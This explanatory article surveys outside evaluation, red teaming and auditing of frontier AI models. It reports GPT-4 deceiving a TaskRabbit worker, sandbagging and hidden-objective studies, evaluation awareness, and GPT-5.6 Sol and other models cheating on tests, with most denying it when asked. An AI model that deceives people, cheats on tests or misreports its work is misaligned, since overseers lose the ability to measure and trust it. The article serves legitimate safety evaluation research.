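# Third-party audits, red teaming and data sharing for frontier AI models

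## What audits, evaluations, red teaming and data sharing are

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies train such models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These developers test their models for danger before release, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network, or work against the people who gave it its task. They increasingly let outsiders run tests too, and a few outsiders now examine the company as well as its models. The main forms of this outside work are evaluation, red teaming and auditing. Developers also share data, which means passing on what they have learned about attacks, tests and failures to each other or to independent researchers.

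Outsiders assess frontier AI models because developers are poorly placed to judge their own. A developer's staff know the model best, but the company also wants to release it, and safety teams can come under pressure to approve it early. Publishing everything would not fix this, because some details would help attackers and others take an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts review the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as already happens in other industries.

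### Evaluation, verification and audit

Everyday usage mixes these words up, but Brundage and colleagues define them separately. *Verification* means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the stated amount of computing power used in training. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. *Assessment* covers either or both. A frontier AI *audit* is a third-party assessment in which the auditor, with "deep, secure access to non-public information", verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

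Suppose a developer announces that a filter stops its model from answering questions about growing dangerous viruses. An outside team would be doing an evaluation if it sent the model a thousand such questions and counted how many it answered. It would be doing verification if it inspected the company's systems to confirm that the filter runs on every product. An auditor would do both, then check whether the filter meets the developer's published policy, find out who can switch it off, and review the records of its failures.

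By this standard, a test through a public interface is not an audit, however good the test is. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist in December 2025. The nearest thing they found was an outside review of an Anthropic risk report. They put it at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Some of the 48 authors have a stake in how these terms are defined, because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all evaluate models for a living.

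In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, the founder of METR, distinguished a benchmark, which is usually just a dataset, from an evaluation, which is a whole protocol. The evaluator first runs the model on practice tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a broken tool. The evaluator then runs the model on the real test tasks and watches for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. Without those steps, a low score may mean only that the tester set the model up badly. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young to certify any system as safe.

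### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix its weaknesses before they cause real harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "adversarial testing" for structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour with techniques that malicious actors might use. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output or banning an abusive account.

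Red teaming is proactive because the team looks for weaknesses before release, or at least before anyone has reported harm. A company that waits for complaints learns about a weakness only from the people it harmed. Brundage and colleagues use penetration testing as their model, in which a company hires people to try to break into its computer systems. Penetration testers search for unlisted failures rather than following a checklist, and they chain small weaknesses together. The company repairs what they find while the testing is still going on. Red teams can also test systems other than models. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

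Red teaming and evaluation overlap, and companies define the boundary differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of particular safeguards, and separates it from expert probing, in which specialists judge how useful the model would be to someone attempting a dangerous task. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracks developers' safety practices, estimates that an outside red teamer typically spends about ten hours trying things freely, while an evaluation team uses partly automated, standardised tests that took it roughly 10,000 hours to develop. That difference explains why he does not accept one as a substitute for the other, since a few days of failed attacks reveal little about what a more skilled or more patient attacker would find.

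### What laboratories might share

Attack transcripts are records of exchanges in which someone tried to get past a safeguard. Another developer can replay them against its own model to check for the same weakness, but an attacker could also use them as instructions. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, removed complete transcripts of its agents' runs from a 2023 report for a similar reason. *Managing risks of our own work* recounts that the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model work through tasks by itself, had said that a description of the team's tests inspired him.

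Test questions let two laboratories measure the same thing in the same way. But the questions or answers can easily get into a model's training data, and then the model's score no longer measures its ability.

Incident records describe what went wrong in actual use, such as a model assisting a fraud or an agent deleting files nobody had asked it to touch. Shayne Longpre argues in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that general-purpose systems have far too many possible flaws for any internal team to cover. He proposes a shared channel where independent experts could report flaws, with legal protection for those who report them and financial incentives to look for them.

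Research findings, such as whether a training method reduces deception or which kind of monitor misses which behaviour, are the easiest to share. Auditors could also pass some of this knowledge between companies. Brundage and colleagues expect that an auditor with several clients would notice patterns no single company can see and would spread the practices that work.

### One model from training to release

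During training, the developer's engineers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The only documents at this stage are internal logs and plans. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Barnes argued that a developer should have to pass a safety evaluation before it builds a much larger model, because use inside the company could be almost as risky as public use.

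Next, the developer's own safety staff test the checkpoints. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety policy and write an internal assessment of whether the model has crossed one. Some of the tests use a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

Outside evaluators usually come in after that. They sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to the model, generally by sending it inputs over the internet and reading its outputs. Some evaluators get more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. It let several other groups read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, where a tester may notice the model underperforming on purpose. The evaluators report to the developer and may publish their own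 version after the developer reviews it. All of this depends on companies choosing to cooperate, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) links short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

At around the same time, red teamers, both staff and hired specialists, attack the safeguards and list the attacks that worked. Engineers fix what they can, and the red team tries again.

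Then the company's leaders decide whether to release the model. With the model, they publish a system card, which describes the tests and their results and often summarizes the outside work. Some developers add a risk report, which sets out their argument about the dangers the model poses. The quality of these documents varies a good deal. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards left out methods and that some developers did not name their outside evaluators.

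After release, the developer monitors use, bans accounts and investigates reports from users and researchers, and this work produces incident records. The developer also keeps changing the product, often without asking the evaluators to test it again. A system card may therefore describe a model that differs somewhat from the one people use a few months later.

### The main outside evaluators

- METR, a nonprofit that lives on donations, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
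- Apollo Research (2024) describes itself as an evaluation organisation for risks from deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that only appear to share their developers' aims.
- SecureBio tests whether models could give dangerous help in biology, with tools such as its Virology Capabilities Test.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, evaluates model behaviour in areas such as rogue agents, manipulation and child safety.
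- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work inside NIST, the federal standards agency.

### The first tests and the first complaints

Outside testing of frontier models for catastrophic risk began in earnest with GPT-4. In March 2023, Barnes announced in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that ARC Evals, her team at the Alignment Research Center, was working with OpenAI and Anthropic as a third-party evaluator. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude could gain resources on its own and evade human control.

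The team thought of the easiest route by which a model might do this, picked out the hardest steps, and set those as tasks. One task was to use a credit card to set up a server running a copy of the model. When the model failed, the testers considered whether a better tool would have helped it succeed, supplied the tool and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person browsed for it, following its instructions. Sometimes a person also chose the best of several answers or corrected a factual error, to approximate what further training might achieve. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 used a worker from the errand service TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. It did much worse at planning a scam. Barnes recalled that it had the right steps but sent the email before building the website that the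 email linked to. The team concluded that the systems available then were not capable enough to pose very large risks.

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that ARC had reached that conclusion without being able to fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and without testing the final version, which was better at some relevant things. Many people still came to think of the team, which had since become METR, as an auditor. By the end of May 2024, METR had published a correction: "We should not be considered to have ‘audited’ GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, METR had no right or duty to tell the public what it found, and nobody had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release.

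In the same month, Stein-Perlman complained in AI Lab Watch that, on the public evidence, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. He knew of only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, but had left the safety training in place and allowed no fine-tuning. He wanted evaluators to have somewhat deeper access than users. If testers can't draw out a dangerous ability with the safeguards off, ordinary users probably can't either. Testers who fail with the safeguards on may simply have met a refusal that a determined attacker could get around.

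The companies' side is thinly documented. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. One reader of the post relayed an unnamed laboratory employee's view that outside evaluators were slow, and worse than the company at bringing out a model's abilities. That may well have been true in 2024, but it doesn't explain why the public should believe a company's own results. Government testers soon filled part of the gap. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that the US and UK institutes jointly tested the model before its release in October 2024.

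By late 2026, outside scrutiny had begun to shift from models tested through an interface to the companies that build them. The main reason, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that a test of the final checkpoint comes too late to catch what a model does inside the company during development, and leaves out the company's own monitoring and procedures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic, a signatory of a White House accord on outside evaluation, began embedded assessment, giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. OpenAI announced pilots with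 four organisations in November. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said these fell well short of the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce, one of the four organisations, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own terms were not comparable to an employee's.

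## What access outside evaluators get

An outside evaluator who types questions into a public chat product is testing the model, its refusal training and the company's filters together. When the product doesn't give a dangerous answer, the evaluator often can't tell which of them prevented it. Deeper access rules out some of these explanations, but it also exposes more of what the developer wants to protect.

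### From the public product to the weights

Outside evaluators can test a public product without anyone's permission, but usage limits can keep them from running enough trials, and customers are already exposed to any danger the tests reveal. Access to a checkpoint before release lets evaluators look for dangers before customers are exposed, though the released version may differ from the one they tested.

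A helpful-only model is a version without the usual refusals. Developers usually also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Evaluators who can turn these on and off can measure how much protection each layer adds. Companies often hide a model's raw chain of thought from customers or show only a summary. Seeing the full text helps evaluators spot deliberate underperformance, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its answer.

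Fine-tuning matters because safety training often hides an ability without removing it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small amount of further training almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An evaluator may also ask for the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Catching a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand answers takes many samples, but with these probabilities an evaluator can estimate how often it occurs from far fewer.

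A deeper level of access covers the model's weights and internal activity. Activations are the numbers a network computes between receiving an input and producing an output, and gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result. Some evaluators want only to read these, while others want to change them and observe the effects.

Evaluators can also get information about the model without interacting with it, such as what went into the training data, how the company ran its own tests, and which safeguards operate where. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a conclusion from its first Frontier Risk Report, that AI agents inside the developers plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge. METR needed outside-the-box information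 to reach that conclusion. Evaluators with employee-like access can look up much of this information themselves.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to define it. The paper separates access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it, then combines the three into access levels.

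| Level | The model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; raw chains of thought; filters on or off | Topics kept out of the training data; the standing instructions given to the model; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether obvious dangers or weaknesses turn up |
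| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Also the methods of the internal tests and the settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days | A firmer upper estimate of ability; where the safeguards are weak |
| AL3, white-box | Also activations, gradients, custom training objectives and the filters themselves | Also the contents of the datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Whether hidden abilities remain; whether the company's own results hold up |

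Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in capability and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model, though developers had granted various parts of AL2. Many real evaluations were too short to qualify as AL1. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which leaves little time to build a new test or rerun one that broke.

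More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Seeing a model's word probabilities can save a hurried team some test runs. But a complete list of training data won't reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), and an evaluator with four days left doesn't have time to use a thousand pages of internal reports.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could help a novice with a dangerous biology task. At AL1, the team switches off the filters and asks the helpful-only model practical laboratory questions. It might also compare how well novices plan the work with and without the model. If the model gives detailed and correct help, that answers the question, and the team needs no deeper access. If the model fails, the team can report only that these testers didn't get such help with these prompts.

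At AL2, the team can train the model on some correct answers and then test it on questions it hasn't seen. If its score rises sharply, the model probably had most of the knowledge already and the first score was too low. If it still fails, the team has better grounds to think that a determined user would fail too. The filters' responses also show which dangerous questions they nearly let through.

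At AL3, the team can find out how much relevant biology the training data contained and read the transcripts of the company's own trials. It can also examine the activations for signs that the model represents the right answer while giving a wrong one. A finding that the model lacks the ability still wouldn't be proof, but it would rest on several kinds of evidence and depend much less on the testers' skill with prompts.

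### The argument against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues base much of their case on how much harder it is to rule out a fault than to find one. A black-box test can prove that a model has a fault by producing it, but no finite number of questions can prove that the fault is absent unless the tester makes further assumptions. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the tester has to guess which ones matter, and those guesses reflect the tester's own biases. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

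Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of access to a model's internal activations with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In their example, an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. An auditor who can only ask the model questions can collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't registering the difference and so can't act on it. But a poor classifier could miss a difference that the model does register, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods were still imperfect.

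The case for giving auditors information is simpler and perhaps stronger. Researchers who could inspect widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors who know which tests a company has already run can spend their time on different ones.

Both sides of this debate have a stake in how much access evaluators get. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

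*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a more careful defence of black-box testing, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Its reasons are that anyone with the access can repeat the test, the same method works on any kind of model, and the results reflect how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues would also keep black-box tests, so the disagreement is about when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

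Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has since strengthened the case for more access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model that can deceive and can recognise a test could look harmless during evaluation and behave differently afterwards. This follows only if examining a model's internals reveals what behavioural tests miss.

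### Testing what access is worth

Researchers have studied that question with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group, not knowing what it is, tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score from its trainers without doing what they wanted. They also trained it to conceal that objective when pressed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective.

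The game showed that people can sometimes uncover a goal that a model has learned to hide. But one model and four teams provide very little evidence about the value of access. The losing team might have lacked skill, luck or the right tools, and if the one loser were picked at random, it would be that team one time in four. The game also didn't include models that had no hidden objective but were designed to provoke false alarms, so it couldn't measure how often a team would report an objective that wasn't there. And the same people couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

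*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell models that sandbag, or conceal their true ability, from innocent ones. Researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It missed one of the two and wrongly accused all three innocent models.

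The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in the sandbagging models, which exposed the one they had missed. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, and in the end the investigators classified two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing.

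This limitation matters less in a test of dangerous abilities, because the evaluator needs to see the model's full performance and doesn't have to settle whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to bring out that performance as a precaution. They warn that the models they set up to underperform deliberately may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that does so on its own. They also say they can't estimate a detection rate from ten models (counting a trial game) and one team of investigators.

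Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to get around the shortage of human investigators. They trained each of 56 versions of an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to resist confessing it. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

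With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised that to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have and the agent spent time investigating them.

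This result seems to weaken the case for white-box access, with two caveats. The winning tools needed more control over the input format than a chat window offers, so "black-box" here meant more access than the public product gives. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, also often ignored its tools or misread good evidence, and a stronger investigator might get more from the same access to the model's internals. Results on other models are mixed too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for a clinical setting. All three white-box tools helped it find racial biases, but one made it worse at finding age biases.

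The games therefore support fine-tuning access most clearly, at least for recovering hidden ability. Charnock and colleagues cite the sandbagging study as evidence for white-box access, but the best method in that study was ordinary fine-tuning, which they classify as AL2. Reading a model's internals has sometimes helped and sometimes misled, and evaluators with this access would still need good tools and time to learn them.

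### Leaks, theft and staff time

In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A developer cannot recall weights once they are public. More limited access carries smaller risks of the same kind. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, a record of the filters' weaknesses would help an attacker, and an evaluator with several clients might carry one company's know-how to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of spreading know-how, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

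Access also takes up the developer's staff time. Staff have to build the interface, vet the evaluators, answer their questions and supervise them, often in the weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison and standard terms, which would at least avoid negotiating everything from scratch each time.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew up a map of the security risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier laboratories, mainly through three workshops. Google supported the project. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against types of harm. A risk is high if the access is a primary means of causing the harm, medium if it meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These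 are some of the ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

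Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove the model's safety training. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a project ends add to the risk at every level of access. They recommend safeguards such as credentials that expire automatically and access limited to what the test requires.

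The ratings are expert judgement, presented as indicative. They also don't separate the risk an evaluator adds from the risk that exists anyway. For example, asking questions is rated "high" for getting past safeguards, but every paying customer can do that. The scheme's terms are also still used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but put the raw chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1.

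### How METR protects what it is given

METR's precautions illustrate what a small organisation takes on when it accepts this kind of access. In February 2026 METR described a policy that sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material restricted to a particular project. Only researchers who work on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and METR staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns that a calendar entry can reveal information by appearing on the display outside a meeting room, and that even a truthful "we don't have access to that one" helps a listener work out which models METR does have.

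An attacker got in the following month, in a way that had little to do with confidentiality levels. METR disclosed in an August 2026 post that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The software protecting the server, largely written by AI, failed to check logins and gave no warning. The attacker found the server, took a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR those credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use enormous amounts of computing and produce odd errors.

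In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could give outsiders access to unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but some outputs from sensitive models had ended up in it by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and set alerts for unusual spending.

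An evaluator with a detailed policy still put sensitive material in the wrong place, which could fairly worry a cautious developer. But METR could cancel the stolen key as soon as it found the theft, and neither incident put a model's weights at risk. That is a reason to let evaluators study a model deeply while its weights stay on the developer's machines.

### Studying a model without taking it away

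Evaluators can run their own analyses on a model's weights through an interface, without copying them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the evaluator develops a test on a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one. Such an interface is hard to build because some combinations of harmless-looking outputs might let a person reconstruct the weights. Evaluators could instead work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

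Neither arrangement does much to protect the evaluator's secrets. If test questions pass through the developer's computers, the developer could read them and train the next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable system has to protect both sides. One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would let a developer prove a statement about a model or dataset without revealing anything else about it.

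Neither technology was ready for routine use on frontier models in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues wrote that such tools would have to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate, and that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave also can't protect what leaves it, so an evaluator who finds weaknesses has to keep the list of them as secure as the model.

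## How an outside team tests a model

An outside team with access to a model still has to decide which dangers to look for, how to bring out the model's full ability and how far to trust the results. METR's reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) are good examples because METR published its doubts along with its findings.

In both cases METR worked through an API, which lets a tester's software send inputs to the model and collect its outputs. OpenAI provided both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (the name suggests its guardrails were off), along with the raw chain of thought. It also sent updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a guide to running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For Opus 5.5, METR had 10 business days of access, half the minimum Charnock and colleagues recommend even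 for black-box testing.

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

An evaluator starts with a scenario in which harm could occur. The scenario should specify who or what would cause the harm, where the model would be running, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For example, an evaluator can test whether an agent running inside a company could take over machines it has no permission to use, but "the model is dangerous at hacking" is too vague to test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five risk areas: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication.

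METR's two evaluations were mainly about AI research and development. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the building of its successors until people could no longer check them properly. For Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Testing the finished model helps answer the first question but does little for the second, which depends on how fast the company was working and why. METR could learn that only from the company's records and staff.

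The evaluator tests the model on smaller tasks that stand for parts of the work at Anthropic, because nobody can compare a year of that work with the model to a year without it. METR used five tasks for Opus 5.5. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments. Three weeks earlier, for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had also used Sunlight, in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

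Evaluators can score the speedrun by time, but they can't score much of a researcher's work that way. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR found that the model solved software tasks that every public model it had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A team using only the software tasks would have missed that weakness and overrated the model as a researcher.

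Tasks also have to be hard enough. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability, because it had too few hard tasks ready to use. Anthropic had run into the same problem with its own tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's autonomy tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to register further improvement. Anthropic therefore based its finding about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

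METR has responded by relying less on its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, it used them only to supplement its main evidence, which was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. That is a reasonable use of ten days, but it means Anthropic supplied most of the evidence for an outside opinion about its own model.

### Getting the model's best performance

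A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the team has tried hard to get a high one. This work, called elicitation, starts with a harness (or scaffold), a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. For its software tasks, METR uses a simple harness called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

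In the protocol Barnes described, the team first uses practice tasks to fix faults in its setup. It keeps the real test tasks out of this process because repeatedly adjusting the setup to them would inflate the score. The team runs the real test only when most of the remaining failures seem to come from the model itself.

A model's refusals can also hide what it is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) therefore gives results for a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 in a test of how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

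The testing budget also affects the result, because an agent can often make progress by working for longer. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a METR measure called the expenditure horizon, the cost above which an agent becomes more expensive than people at solving the same problem. On the NanoGPT speedrun, people have found improvements of roughly 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. METR let six models work on the problem with a computing budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by 1% to 1.5%. A team that stopped each run after $50 might have concluded that none of the six models could speed up the training.

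Most mistakes in elicitation make the model look weaker than it is. An outside team might also have only ten days to test a model, while users will have months to find better prompts and tools. So a careful evaluator allows for the possibility that users will get the model to do things the team could not.

### Repeated trials and a human yardstick

A model can solve a task once and fail it the next time with the same prompt, so one attempt is weak evidence of what it can do. The team runs each task several times and estimates a success rate, p. How much a given rate matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 10% success rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance. By contrast, an agent that must complete ten steps in a row without a mistake finishes only about 35% of the time,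 even with a 90% success rate per step.

A success rate also needs something to compare it with. METR's best-known comparison with people is the *time horizon*. Skilled people do each task while METR records how long they take, and the model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's July 2026 report on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation explains, the horizon refers to the time a person would take and not to how long the model runs. It isn't a measure of reliability either. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would still fail one in five of the tasks that take a person three hours.

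### How cheating spoiled a measurement

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR chose to score these runs.

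| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Much of this spread comes from the long tasks. After METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it had little evidence of where the model's success rate starts to fall.

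None of the three treatments is clearly right. Scoring cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the work without it. Scoring it as success gives credit for work the model never did. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model cheats at random, and it may well cheat most on the tasks it can't otherwise solve. Finding and exploiting a bug in a test environment is also a hacking skill, which complicates the choice for anyone worried about dangerous abilities.

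The choice of method also affects how the model ranks against its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is below that under the standard method and far above it under the other two. METR didn't consider any of the three GPT-5.6 Sol figures a robust measurement.

All of this depends on catching the cheating. METR uses other language models to search transcripts for it, and in October 2025 released MALT, a set of labelled transcripts for testing how well such monitors work. The set includes confirmed cases of cheating and deliberate underperformance, and many normal runs. An evaluator needs both kinds because a monitor that flagged every run would catch all the cheating without distinguishing it from normal behaviour.

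Britain's AI Security Institute found the same behaviour when it tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cyber tasks often ask an agent to break into a practice system and bring back a piece of data as proof. An agent that gets the data by a shortcut hasn't demonstrated the skill the task is meant to test, so its score overstates that skill. Testers also have to check the logs, because they can't rely on a model to admit that it cheated.

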